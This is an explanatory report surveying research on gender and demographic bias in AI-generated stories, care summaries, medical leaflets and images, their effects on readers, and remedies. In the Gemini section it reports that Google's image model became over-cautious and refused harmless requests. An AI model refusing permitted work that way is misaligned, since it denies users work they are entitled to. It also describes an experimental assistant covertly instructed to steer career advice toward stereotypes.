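A 150-word story has about 5.2 agency words when written for a son and 4.8 for a daughter, along with 6.9 communion words for a son and 7.4 for a daughter. A parent wouldn't notice a difference of half a word, but the balance shifted towards agency for sons in all 15 models with enough usable stories, and the pooled results had the same direction for every country and every storyteller. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest shift, with a ratio of agency to communion words about 50% higher for sons. Mistral 7B had the smallest, which could have been due to chance.

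Models produced this pattern in different ways. GPT-4.1 used less communion language for sons and about as much agency language, while Gemma 3 12B did the reverse. Words about careers were more than twice as common in stories for sons, but they appeared only 320 times in the collection, so that result is weak evidence about the jobs in the stories.

Muthukumarana and colleagues counted words about all the characters, and a story for a son may have a girl or a fox as its hero, so the study doesn't show that sons got braver heroes. Three people also compared 50 matched pairs of stories. Their ratings matched the word counts fairly well for communion (correlation 0.67), but poorly for agency (0.25) and hardly at all for ability (0.04), so the communion result is the best supported. The models clearly chose different words for sons, but the raters did not reliably see more agency in stories with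 more agency words.

Every prompt gave the child's gender, so the results can't show whether models adjust their stories for daughters, sons or both, or which version a parent who just wrote "my child" would get.

*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* reports a similar earlier finding about letters of recommendation: GPT-3.5 used more words for independence and achievement in letters for men, and more communal language in letters for women. A difference of half a word matters little in a bedtime story, but differences between letters may matter more because an employer may compare two of them side by side.

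### One care record, two summaries

A summary of care needs should be the same for a man and a woman with identical needs. Rickman tested this with real records of 617 older people receiving care from a London council. He made a male and a female version of each record, so the one about "Mrs Smith", aged 87 and unable to get around her flat alone, also had a version about "Mr Smith". Four models summarized both versions at six lengths. The two newer ones, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, were small models from 2024.

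Llama 3's summaries showed no significant difference between men and women on any measure, but Gemma's did. In summaries about men, Gemma used about 5% more words for physical health problems and 8% more for mental health problems. It called men's situations "complex" 167 times and women's 105 times. Of its 19 uses of "disabled", 18 were about men.

A care manager reading these summaries could miss a woman's health problems. In one pair, Gemma listed the man's delirium, chest infection and Covid-19, but wrote only that the woman had "health complications" after her fall. In another, the man's summary included a fractured bone in his neck, while the woman's referred to her "current situation" and healthcare needs. Rickman searched for medical terms that the models had invented and found only 18 cases in about 1.6 million checks, so Gemma was leaving out women's problems rather than making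 up men's.

Gemma's summaries of women were more positive, but that could put women at a disadvantage. Councils allocate care by need, and a cheerful summary that omits a broken bone makes the need look smaller. Measuring tone alone could therefore make the bias look favourable to women. Rickman did not test whether social workers would act differently after reading the two versions, and an assessment in person could reveal needs that the summary left out.

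Llama 3's clean result also calls for some caution, because Rickman had used Llama 3 to tidy the records and swap the genders, so it was summarizing text it had already rewritten. He also cites research that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarized Wikipedia content. Still, the contrast with Gemma shows that language models don't inevitably produce unequal summaries.

### Words that blame the patient

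Generated text can also describe a patient in stigmatizing language, which blames or belittles people for an illness. A common example is "addict", which many clinicians replace with "person with an addiction". *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions*, a review of research on substance use, reports that models often used labels such as "addict" and "alcoholic", particularly when the user had used them first. Repeating the user's word may be fine when users are describing themselves. It is harder to defend when a clinician types it about a patient and the model repeats it in a letter the patient will read.

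An opinion piece on Doximity, a network for doctors, cites a study in which 35% of responses from 14 models to 60 clinical questions contained stigmatizing language. *Toward safer digital sexual health communication* compared newer models' answers about sexually transmitted infections, and those from DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 scored higher for destigmatizing language than those from GPT-5.4. Longer answers tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.41), so part of the difference may be that some models wrote more.

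Stigma can appear in a model's reasoning even when the final answer looks neutral. Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026), who work at the online therapy company BetterHelp, argue that multiple-choice tests therefore miss it, and they looked for stigmatizing language in models' reasoning about people with psychological conditions. Yesil Science's *Large Language Models Generate Stigmatizing Language During Reasoning Over Real-World Clinical Data* (2026), a news summary of research on the same problem, reports that models trained to reason through clinical decisions generate and amplify biased language. Such language matters most if clinicians read the reasoning or if the wording changes the decision.

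Some evidence suggests that wording can change a model's decision. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) applies the counterfactual test to the wording of patient notes about sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain. The study gave nine leading models notes with stigmatizing language of varying intensity and found that this language skewed their decisions. A model that writes stigmatizing language into a record could therefore distort the advice another model gives later, although this is an inference from separate experiments.

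### What belongs in a leaflet for women

Changing the pronouns in the care records should have made no difference to the result. Rickman had removed records that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts, such as one about a mastectomy, because swapping their pronouns would not have produced a comparable case. Elsewhere in medicine, treating everyone the same can leave out something important. Women having a heart attack are more likely than men to have symptoms other than the classic chest pain, such as fatigue, nausea or back pain, which often delays their diagnosis.

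Khan and Vaidean (2026), in *GPT-4 improves sex-specificity in cardiovascular patient education but may perpetuate gender biases*, tested whether a model could add sex-specific information to patient leaflets. In August 2025, they took seven leaflets from a Google search for how to prevent a heart attack and had GPT-4, already an old model by then, rewrite each one once for a 55-year-old man and once for a 55-year-old woman. The prompts asked for differences in symptoms, risks and prevention "where clinically established".

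They scored the leaflets on a 10-point checklist of sex-specific content. The original leaflets had a median score of 3, and those from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Britain's National Health Service scored 0. The median rose to 7 in the versions for men and 10 in those for women. All seven versions for women covered symptoms more common in women and the effect of menopause on risk.

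Some versions also added stereotypes. Three versions for women said, without clinical evidence, that women are more stressed or more affected by stress than men, while the matching versions for men described stress as a risk for anyone. One version for men claimed men are more likely to "bottle up emotions". GPT-4 kept housekeeping and gardening as examples of exercise in one leaflet for women but dropped both from the version for men.

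The versions for men also left out useful facts. Four of the seven didn't mention erectile dysfunction, which can be an early sign of heart disease, even though the prompt asked for biological risk factors more common in men. Khan and Vaidean could not tell whether the cause was the training data or the way GPT-4 interpreted the prompt.

These results come from only 14 rewritten leaflets, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. The increase for men was not statistically significant in a direct comparison with the originals, and the two raters' scores for the men's versions agreed poorly. Khan and Vaidean also did not have a clinician check each claim for accuracy.

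### Default or stereotype

The leaflets show why there is no simple rule about using a reader's identity. A model that ignores it tends to write the default text, such as a leaflet that never mentions women's symptoms, while a model that uses it may add a stereotype, such as a claim that women feel more stress. Both problems can appear in the same text. All three leaflets with the claims about women and stress scored 10 out of 10 on the checklist, so a hospital that looked only at the score would have approved them.

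Whether identity belongs in the text depends on what it changes for the reader. Sex affects which heart attack symptoms a person should know about, but it doesn't affect whether a care manager needs to know about a patient's broken neck bone. Even a real average difference may be irrelevant. If women did report more stress on average, that wouldn't show how stressed a particular woman is, and a leaflet's advice on managing stress could be the same for her as for a man.

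It also matters whether the model adds information or removes it. A woman who will have chest pain loses nothing by reading that some women have nausea instead, provided the leaflet still mentions chest pain. But a man who likes gardening is worse off if his leaflet no longer counts it as exercise. A leaflet can include both sexes' symptoms, so the dilemma is easier to avoid there than in a short story, where the nurse usually has to be one person.

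A name is a weaker basis for tailoring than a stated fact. Eloundou and colleagues note that demographic traits can't be reliably inferred from a name, which is a reason to ignore it outside uses such as greetings and forms. They also note that if people with certain names do tend to prefer certain answers, using the name could please more users on average. But this again relies on the likely guess, which fails users who differ from others with similar names.

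Mentioning an identity doesn't always make a medical answer worse. *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models* tested four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, with 38 prompts, paired so that one mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity and the other didn't. Identity was relevant to care in some of the situations but not in others. Depending on the model, reviewers judged 43% to 62% of responses inappropriate when the prompt mentioned an identity, and 47% to 65% when it didn't. The high rates for prompts that didn't mention an identity suggest that the models were often unreliable for everyone. The kinds of error could still differ, such as a missed risk in one answer and a prejudiced assumption in another.

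### Eight users, the same three questions

A chatbot could ask users what they want instead of guessing, but it might ask everyone the same questions. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two people who ask how to treat lower back pain. A physical therapist wants anatomical detail and treatment protocols, while a patient with no medical training wants simple steps. Neither is likely to say so unless asked.

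The study trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, to ask five questions about a user's preferences before another model wrote the answer. In one medical task, it asked eight simulated users with entirely different preferences the same first three questions, about hands-on verification, storytelling and error prevention. None of the three matched anything any user cared about. Each user answered four of the five questions with no strong preference, but the model didn't change its approach.

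Bose and colleagues blame their training method for the model's reliance on a fixed list of questions. They rewarded the model only for its final answer, so it could not learn which questions had helped. It settled on a list that worked adequately on average, for much the same reason that a system judged on average fit favours the majority.

When two users answered a question differently, the next question never changed for maths problems, and changed 21% to 28% of the time for the other three kinds of task. A much simpler statistical method, which had learned which preferences tend to occur together, changed its next question 39% to 62% of the time.

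The system trained to ask questions often did worse than one that asked nothing and assumed every user had average preferences. The table compares the two. A score of 0 is as good as an answer written without any information about the user's preferences, and 100 is as good as one written with full knowledge of them.

| Task | Five questions from the trained model | No questions, average preferences |
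|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 71 | 73 |
| Maths | 76 | 74 |
| Social reasoning | 71 | 82 |
| Common sense | 55 | 72 |

The gap in medicine is too small to mean much, but the gaps in the last two rows are large. Bose and colleagues made the test deliberately hard by removing the most common preferences and having the simulated users volunteer nothing. A real user could interrupt irrelevant questions and say what he wanted. The preferences were about style, such as tone and level of detail, so the study doesn't show how well a model would ask about identity.

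## What do such outputs do to the people who read them?

Only studies of people can show how generated text affects them. Readers might notice how a model portrays people like them and feel misrepresented. They might also change their beliefs about a group or make different choices. These effects can occur separately. A male nurse may be tired of reading about nurses named Sarah without thinking any less of male nurses, while a teenager who never notices the pattern may still conclude that nursing isn't for boys.

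In experiments, a few biased images have changed people's estimates of who does a job, at least for a few minutes, and biased suggestions have changed what people write. There is much less evidence about lasting effects.

### 150,000 stories and no readers

In *The Psychosocial Impacts of Generative AI Harms*, Vassel, Shieh and colleagues (2024) analysed 150,000 stories about students in class, drawn from those Shieh and colleagues had collected. In about 93% of the 13,346 stories about a student called Maria, she was struggling and needed help. Of the 47 stories that mentioned Native Americans, more than three quarters treated them as a historical subject for someone else to study.

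Some of the counts are too small to support the conclusions. Priya was a star student in 52 of her 68 stories (76%), which Vassel and colleagues connect with the stereotype of Asian Americans as a "model minority". But all 52 came from Google's PaLM 2, and she was the struggling student in every story from the other models that used the name.

Vassel and colleagues inferred the psychological harm and did not test the stories on readers. They selected the most troubling stories and argued from earlier psychology research that these could weaken students' sense of belonging or cause stereotype threat, in which people perform worse because they fear confirming a negative stereotype about their group. They describe this as a risk and call for studies to test it.

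The earlier experiments differ greatly from reading a chatbot's story. In one cited experiment, women expressed a preference for the arts over maths after words such as "lipstick" flashed past too quickly to notice. In another, Asian American women did better on a maths test after being reminded that they were Asian, and worse after being reminded that they were women. A student who reads about Maria sees no hidden words and usually doesn't take a test straight afterwards.

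Psychologists also dispute how large the effect of stereotype threat is. Flore, Mulder and Wicherts (2018) registered their methods in advance, tested about 2,000 Dutch secondary-school students, and found no effect on girls' maths scores. An audit that relies on stereotype threat therefore identifies a way stories might do harm, but can't measure how many students they affect.

### What people notice and what they want

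Whether a picture disappoints someone depends partly on what they expected. *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025) combined an audit of image generators with a qualitative study of how users' mental images compared with the generated ones. The comparison can reveal a mismatch, but a match doesn't mean the image is fair, because someone who imagines every engineer as a man will be satisfied with a picture of a man.

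Sim, Brigham and colleagues asked 525 Americans how image generators should show women and men at work (*Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias*, 2025). The most popular choice was matching the real workforce (44%), followed by showing equal numbers (32%). Another 18% said it didn't matter, 4% wanted images that went against the stereotype, and 1.3% wanted exaggeration. The low support for exaggeration is hard to reconcile with Kay and colleagues' finding that people tend to pick images that fit the stereotype, so what people say they want may not reliably predict what they choose.

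The answers also depended on what people had just seen. Women usually preferred accuracy if they had looked at pictures of objects, and equal numbers of men and women if they had looked at pictures that balanced or reversed the usual genders. Men preferred accuracy in every case. The survey covered policy, though, not whether people felt a model had misrepresented them.

People may also fail to notice that a biased system has influenced them. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), people estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right and then saw an algorithm's estimate. A biased algorithm made their estimates more biased by about as much as an accurate one made them more accurate, but they thought the accurate one had influenced them more. Asking users whether a chatbot has changed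 their views could therefore miss much of the effect.

### A few photographs of strangers

People's estimates of a group's makeup seem fairly easy to shift. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) showed Americans six images from Stable Diffusion XL, a popular image generator. Some saw a uniform set, such as six bearded Middle Eastern men, and others saw a varied one. They then estimated a percentage, such as what percentage of Middle Eastern men have beards. For each question, another 135 people answered without seeing any images.

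Compared with those people, viewers of the uniform sets gave higher estimates of how many workers in certain jobs are men, how many Middle Eastern men have beards and how many Middle Eastern women cover their heads. The uniform sets had no significant effect on estimates of how many workers are White. The varied sets lowered all four estimates. It made no significant difference whether the researchers attributed the images to AI or to an artist.

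The procedure probably gave the images more influence than they would have on an ordinary web page. For example, people had to describe the facial hair of all six men before estimating how many men have beards. A lower estimate is also not necessarily more accurate, although AlDahoul and colleagues count it as a reduction in bias.

Glickman and Sharot used shorter exposures. In their experiment, 100 participants repeatedly looked at six faces and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They then saw Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and did the task again. White men made up 85% of the generated managers. Participants chose a White man 32.4% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.2% of the time afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28.4% to 27.3%.

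The difference between the two changes is about 7 percentage points, or 0.46 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 13 points. A follow-up experiment with a slightly different task gave similar results. Together, these results are good evidence of an immediate effect, but its size is uncertain. Some participants may also have answered in line with the pictures they had just seen without changing their minds about real financial managers. Glickman and Sharot say further research needs to establish how long the effect lasts.

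The nearest evidence of a longer-lasting effect comes from image searches. Stanford University (2024) describes an experiment by Guilbeault and colleagues in which people looked up occupations online. Those who searched for images showed stronger gender bias than those who searched for text, and some of the bias remained three days later. But the experiment compared images with text, not biased images with balanced ones. The participants also had to find and upload a picture, which may have made it more memorable than one a chatbot supplies.

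### Men, women and brilliance

Implicit associations may be harder to change than estimates. Sim and colleagues ran three studies with 1,881 participants in total, who thought they were trying out a new image generator. In the main conditions, participants saw four pictures for each of 12 jobs, such as physicist and nurse, and the researchers controlled how many showed women. An Implicit Association Test then measured how much more strongly participants linked brilliance with men than with women, with a score of 0 meaning no difference.

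| What people saw before the test | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects only, such as books and DVDs | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| All workers of the stereotyped gender | 0.18 | – | – |
| Three in four of the stereotyped gender | 0.15 | – | – |
| Equal numbers of women and men | 0.22 | – | 0.17 |
| All workers of the other gender | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| No pictures | – | 0.18 | – |

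Stereotyped pictures did not detectably increase the bias. For the all-stereotyped set, the confidence interval rules out an increase of more than about 0.16 standard deviations, but not a smaller one. The pictures in the first study also had no significant effect on what people openly said about gender and brilliance.

Pictures that reversed the stereotype did little better. In the first study, they reduced the bias by 0.29 standard deviations. In the second, the reduction was significant only when compared with people who had seen no pictures, and in the third there was no reduction. The paper's abstract mentions only the first two results. The simple average of the three comparisons with the objects-only group is a reduction of about 0.11 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

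AlDahoul and colleagues cite research suggesting that seeing women in science can motivate girls to enter it, and many people hope that more varied AI output would have the same effect. Sim and colleagues' results cast some doubt on that hope but don't refute it, because the study didn't measure career ambitions. If seeing a whole set of female physicists doesn't reliably weaken the link between men and brilliance, seeing a few more of them in AI-generated pictures may not change many careers. Generated faces may also be poor role models if a role model needs to be someone a girl knows or admires.

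A null result from one 15-minute session does not show that years of stereotyped pictures are harmless. People who used image generators more often also expressed more sexist views, but this is only a correlation, and something else could have caused both.

### Words on loan

Biased output affects people most directly when they use it for a task. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025), people chose words to describe strangers based on their faces, first alone and then with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Across four experiments with 782 participants, stereotyped suggestions strengthened people's gender bias, and suggestions that went against the stereotype reversed it.

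The stereotyped advice was more persuasive than the reversed advice. In the second experiment, with 191 participants, people's bias was 46% as large as the bias in the advice when it was stereotyped, but only 29% as large when it was reversed. People accepted masculine words for women as readily as feminine ones, but resisted feminine words for men. A chatbot that described a male nurse as gentle might meet more resistance than one that described a female engineer as assertive. The experiments show that people followed the advice while it was on screen, but not whether they kept believing it afterward.

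In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) asked 123 students to write a career plan for an imaginary graduate. The biographies came in male and female versions that differed only in name and pronouns. Some students worked alone, and others had help from Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had instructed one version of the assistant to steer men and women towards stereotyped jobs without disclosing this, and another to consider only experience and skills.

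The researchers then measured the share of sentences about goals, independence or achievement. This share was higher in essays about men than in essays about women, by 12 percentage points without AI, 24 with the biased assistant and 3 with the neutral one. The biased assistant mainly reduced such language in essays about women and had little effect on essays about men. It also led more students to recommend a job that fitted the stereotype; 71% of its users did so.

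Each average comes from only about 20 essays, so the apparent improvement from the neutral assistant could be chance. The biased assistant's effect is more convincing, but that assistant had instructions to stereotype. When it wrote essays by itself, the gap was 34 points, far larger than the differences in ordinary models' bedtime stories for sons and daughters. Students may also have kept the assistant's sentences without agreeing with them, though those sentences would still matter to a woman who received the career plan.

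Shorter suggestions have weaker effects. In *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), 414 people wrote stories on their phones, most of them with a keyboard that suggested the next word. Even without suggestions, they gave a character called Joe a bride twelve times as often as a groom. Stereotyped suggestions did not significantly change the characters' genders, but suggestions that went against the stereotype changed some of them.

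In stories about a new president, men made up 94% of the presidents with a clear gender when the keyboard made no suggestions, 97% when it suggested men and 70% when it suggested women. People already wrote about men so often that a stereotyped keyboard could barely raise the share. In such cases, the main harm of biased output may be that it leaves people's assumptions unchanged when more varied output could have changed them.

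In *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content*, Gao, Xia and Zhong (2025) ran five experiments with 2,994 American adults and found that people were more likely to select a stereotyped image when more of the options were stereotyped. Chance explains part of this, since someone who picks at random from ten images, eight of them stereotyped, will choose a stereotyped one 80% of the time. But people's existing biases also contributed. Telling people about the problem made them less likely to choose stereotypes that seemed harmful, but not those that seemed harmless. Most people would probably consider a story about a female nurse harmless.

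Evidence on higher-stakes decisions comes mainly from tools that give recommendations. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports on an experiment in which people choosing between job applicants went along with an AI's racial preferences unless the bias was obvious. But a love story doesn't recommend a choice, so the experiment doesn't show that reading about Sarah would make someone less likely to hire a male nurse.

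### A study of months, not minutes

A more convincing study would follow people who already use a chatbot for their own purposes. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to use the usual version or one that writes more varied characters for several months. Nobody would get more stereotyped output than before. This would also avoid a weakness of most of the experiments above, in which paid participants look at material they didn't ask for and may guess what the researchers want to find.

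The effects can build up with repeated exposure. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy, and after each judgement saw the answer of an AI that leaned towards "sad". Over 300 rounds, the share of their initial answers that were "sad" rose from 51% to 61%. The experiment took place in a single session and didn't involve stereotypes, so it isn't clear whether occasional stories read over months would have a similar cumulative effect or be forgotten.

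The study would also need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two equal groups, researchers need about

15.7 / d²

people in each. For a difference of 0.3, that is about 175 people per group, roughly what Sim and colleagues had. For a difference of 0.1, it is about 1,570. If the main question is how output affects male nurses or Native American students, the study needs that many of them, because an average over all users could hide an effect on a small group.

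Finally, the researchers would have to choose an outcome before they started and measure it again some time after the exposure ended. The outcome could be which courses students sign up for, or simply whether the nurse still asks the chatbot for stories.

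## What reduces the problem, and at what cost?

Most remedies address either the default or the stereotype, but not both. A model told to avoid stereotypes may still name every nurse Sarah, while a model that varies its characters may write more male nurses but make every story about their masculinity. The easiest remedies change only the prompt. Others change how developers train the model or what information it receives about the user.

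### Tell the model to avoid stereotypes

Le Jeune and colleagues tested whether an extra instruction would reduce stereotypes in their StereoTales stories. They gave 23 models the same 3,555 prompts three times: once unchanged, once with a request for "fairness and objectivity", and once with an instruction not to "propagate or rely on stereotypes". They then counted the associations between characters' traits, as in their main study.

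| Extra instruction | All associations | Harmful associations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 393 | 94 |
| Be fair and objective | 379 | 94 |
| Avoid stereotypes | 327 | 81 |

Asking for fairness made no detectable difference. Forbidding stereotypes reduced the total number of associations by 17%, far more than chance would explain, and the number of harmful ones by 14%. The drop in harmful associations is less certain. Of these, 64 appeared both with and without the ban, 30 appeared only without it, and 17 appeared only with it. The one-sided p-value for the 30-to-17 split is 0.039, which rises to 0.118 after correcting for three comparisons. Harmful associations also fell no faster than the total, so the ban seems to have weakened the links between traits in general.

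The paper's main text describes the second instruction as encouraging diverse and inclusive characters, but its wording doesn't mention diversity or inclusion. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when someone asks for diverse characters. It also can't detect a change in defaults because of its lift threshold.

An instruction of this kind costs almost nothing, but it can overshoot, as it did with GPT-4's patient cases.

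### Choose the characters outside the model

Someone who needs a set of characters can set each character's traits before the model writes anything. *VERA-MH* (2026), which tests chatbots in simulated conversations about mental health, uses 100 imaginary users. Clinicians decided how many should be at each level of suicide risk, and the researchers assigned other traits, such as age and gender, at random. GPT-5.2 supplied only biographical details and a suggested phrase for each user.

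For the 200 nurses in a training course, a spreadsheet could list 26 (13%) as men before the model writes each one. This fixes the default completely, and it doesn't depend on the model's ability to sample, which was poor in GPT-4o's 70/30 test. But somebody has to choose the target, and assigning each trait independently can produce impossible combinations, such as a 22-year-old nurse with thirty years' experience.

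The model may still stereotype the people it writes about. Because of this concern, *VERA-MH* leaves race out of the profiles and withholds the names from the model that plays the users. That reduces the risk, but it also means the test can't compare how chatbots treat users of different races.

Giving an AI persona a detailed life story doesn't necessarily reduce stereotyping. *FocusGen* (2026) is a design tool in which a focus group of AI personas suggests directions for a visual design. The personas widened the range of designs, but a language model had written their backstories from demographic traits. The researchers, who did no formal bias audit, warn that this may "launder stereotypical associations into fluent individual narratives". People who want to be surprised may also mistake a stereotype for a fresh idea. In one session, changing a single gender filter produced robot mascots,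 which delighted the participants, and they adopted the idea.

Developers can also check the finished text. *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (2025) describes a classifier that identifies stereotypes about gender, jobs and disability in generated personas. Caregivers and specialists also noticed problems with the interface design and with how the system delivered its replies, which a text classifier would miss. The study concludes that human feedback remains essential. Checking one persona at a time would also miss a default, because a default only becomes visible across many personas.

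### Five stories instead of one

Zhang and colleagues propose a way to get more varied output from a model that post-training has narrowed. Their method, Verbalized Sampling, asks for several answers at once and a probability for each. Adapted for the nurse, the prompt would be something like this:

> Write five short love stories about a nurse. Give the probability of each one, and sample them at random from the full range of stories you could write.

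A second version asks for unusual answers only, each with a probability below 0.10.

The idea is that the most typical reply depends on the kind of request. A request for one joke about coffee typically gets the most familiar coffee joke, while a request for jokes with probabilities typically gets a spread of jokes, which should be closer to the range the model learned in pretraining. When Claude 4 Sonnet had to give probabilities for the names of US states, its figures were close to each state's frequency in the RedPajama training text (a KL divergence of 0.12).

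In tests on models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Verbalized Sampling produced poems, stories and jokes that were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from ordinary requests. The diversity score is 1 minus the average similarity of the embeddings. One prompt asked for a story beginning "Without a goodbye". In all three examples from ordinary requests, a woman called Elara disappears and leaves a man called Liam behind. With Verbalized Sampling, a friend announces by email that he is moving to Patagonia in one story, the last star in the universe goes out in another, and a DJ collapses mid-song in a third.

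People noticed the difference too. Thirty raters per task judged pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| | One answer per request | A list of answers | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a plain list produced nearly all of the improvement for jokes, but it made almost no difference for stories unless combined with a request for probabilities.

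Verbalized Sampling recovers only part of the diversity that post-training removes. Poems from Tulu, a 70-billion-parameter model, had a diversity score of 45.4% before post-training. After preference tuning, poems from ordinary requests scored 10.8%, and those from Verbalized Sampling scored about 30%. The basic version of the method also lowered writing quality somewhat, though less in larger models. Versions in which the model reasons first or answers over several turns avoided this loss, and improved quality in larger models.

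None of these scores measure who is in the stories. Five love stories set in five different hospitals could score as very diverse even if each is about a female nurse with a boyfriend. A model that moves back towards its pretraining distribution also moves back towards the skews in its pretraining text.

The method also suits some users better than others. Suppose it did raise the share of male nurses to 13%, and that the five stories were independent. The chance that at least one of them featured a man would be

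1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 50%

A lecturer who needs a varied set can use all five stories. The nurse who wants one story has to read all five for an even chance of finding one about a man, and that man may well have a wife. If the chatbot shows him only one of the five, picked at random, his chance of getting a story about a man is back to 13%.

Sakana AI's *String Seed of Thought*, a method presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, makes a model's answers vary across separate requests. The prompt instructs the model to write a random string of characters and then work out its choice from that string. For example, the model could turn the characters into numbers, add them up, keep the last two digits and make the nurse male if the result is below 13. According to Sakana AI, reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 came close to true random sampling this way. A string may work better than the single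 random number that GPT-4o had to pick, because a small change anywhere in the string can alter the result. The method would suit a company whose users each request one story, because the shares across users would be right, although chance would still decide what each user got.

### Train on the people the model should resemble

A prompt must be included with every request, while training changes the output for every user. Skobelev and colleagues trained small models on real survey respondents' answers, which brought the variety of the models' answers close to that of the respondents. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 739 conversations in which one person asked another to donate to a charity. The model played the person being asked, as a benchmark for their own prompting method, Verbalized Sampling. With that method and no extra training, GPT-4.1, a more capable model, matched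 the trained Llama model's spread of donations.

Data from members of a group could in principle reduce stereotypes as well as defaults, because they would supply the details themselves. Neither experiment tested this. The main difficulty is collecting the data. A developer would need stories written by male nurses and used with their permission, and then the same for every other group that the model portrays badly.

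### The wrong soldiers

Developers can also tune a model to show a range of people without using data from any particular population. In February 2024, Google began letting its Gemini app generate images of people. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users were angry about pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and about the app's apparent refusal to generate white people. Google turned the feature off within about three weeks of launching it.

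Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned Gemini's image generator to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity, but it hadn't accounted for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some responses were "completely unacceptable" and promised better testing and launch procedures, according to an NPR report that Michigan Public (2024) carried.

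The tuning was meant to correct the default, but it failed on prompts whose context already implied race or gender. A request for a German soldier in 1943 doesn't mention race, but most such soldiers were white. A general rule to vary race and gender applies to that request in the same way as to one for a football player. The mistake was more serious than an anachronism because it showed people as members of a regime that persecuted them.

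Google brought back images of people later that year with a new model, Imagen 3, at first only for paying users and in English. Google's *New in Gemini* mentions technical improvements, better evaluation sets and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures, but doesn't explain how the company changed the tuning.

Requests for diversity can make other image models less accurate about history too. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 for pictures of people who took part in historical events, such as the Founding Fathers of the United States. They measured how often the images correctly included or left out each of seven racial groups. For DALL-E 3, adding a request for diverse racial groups lowered this accuracy from 64.9% to 56.6%. When a language model first looked up the participants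 on Wikipedia and added its findings to the prompt, accuracy rose to 68.6%, higher than with no request for diversity. These figures are rough because software estimated each person's race from their face, but the improvement suggests that a model can diversify the people it depicts more sensibly when it has the relevant facts.

*Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of error with 60 prompts. Twenty, such as "farmer", left race and gender open, and the other 40, such as "pope", fixed one of them. Most models kept the fixed traits but showed too little variety on the open prompts. Google's Imagen 3 was one of these, possibly because Google had pulled back too far on adding variety, but the test included no earlier Google model for comparison. Adobe's Firefly showed the most variety but also changed fixed traits most often.

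The best results came from Stable Diffusion 3.5 combined with a language model, Llama 3, which identified what each prompt left open and rewrote it accordingly. This combination beat Firefly on both kinds of prompt. However, it adds a step for every image, and Llama's rewrites set the new default for who can be a samurai or a chief executive. Sixty prompts are also too few to show how well it would work across the full range of requests.

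### Girls can fight fires, but can boys be nurses?

Tuning for inclusion may correct a stereotype in only one direction. Fulgu and Capraro (2024), in *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, gave three OpenAI models 40 sentences in the style of a schoolchild, spelling mistakes included, and asked for the name, age and gender of a possible writer. Half the sentences fitted a stereotype of girls and half a stereotype of boys. When the writer wanted to be a firefighter, GPT-3.5 described the writer as a girl every time, and GPT-4 did so most of the time. But when the writer wanted to be a nurse, all three models described a girl in all ten attempts.

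Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, repeated the test on ten models released between April 2025 and June 2026. The table shows how often the three older models and six of the newer ones went against the stereotype, with a nonbinary writer counted as half.

| Model | "Girls'" sentences attributed to a boy | "Boys'" sentences attributed to a girl |
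|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 4% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 25% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 16% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% | 28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 9% |
| Qwen3.6 | 25% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 32% | 4% |

Fulgu and Capraro attribute the older pattern to post-training, arguing that efforts to include women in men's roles have gone further than efforts to include men in women's roles. That is plausible, but they didn't test any model before its post-training. Part of their evidence is that GPT-3.5 sometimes cited "diversity" when they asked about its choices, but a model's explanation of its own answer is weak evidence of the cause.

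The newer results show that this pattern is not inevitable, since only two of the ten models still had it. In one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was not statistically significant without the three pairs of sentences that stated the child's gender. Three models had the opposite pattern, and the other five, including GPT-5.5, showed no significant difference. Equal treatment does not mean an absence of stereotypes, however, as GPT-5.5 followed the stereotype about nine times out of ten for both kinds of sentence.

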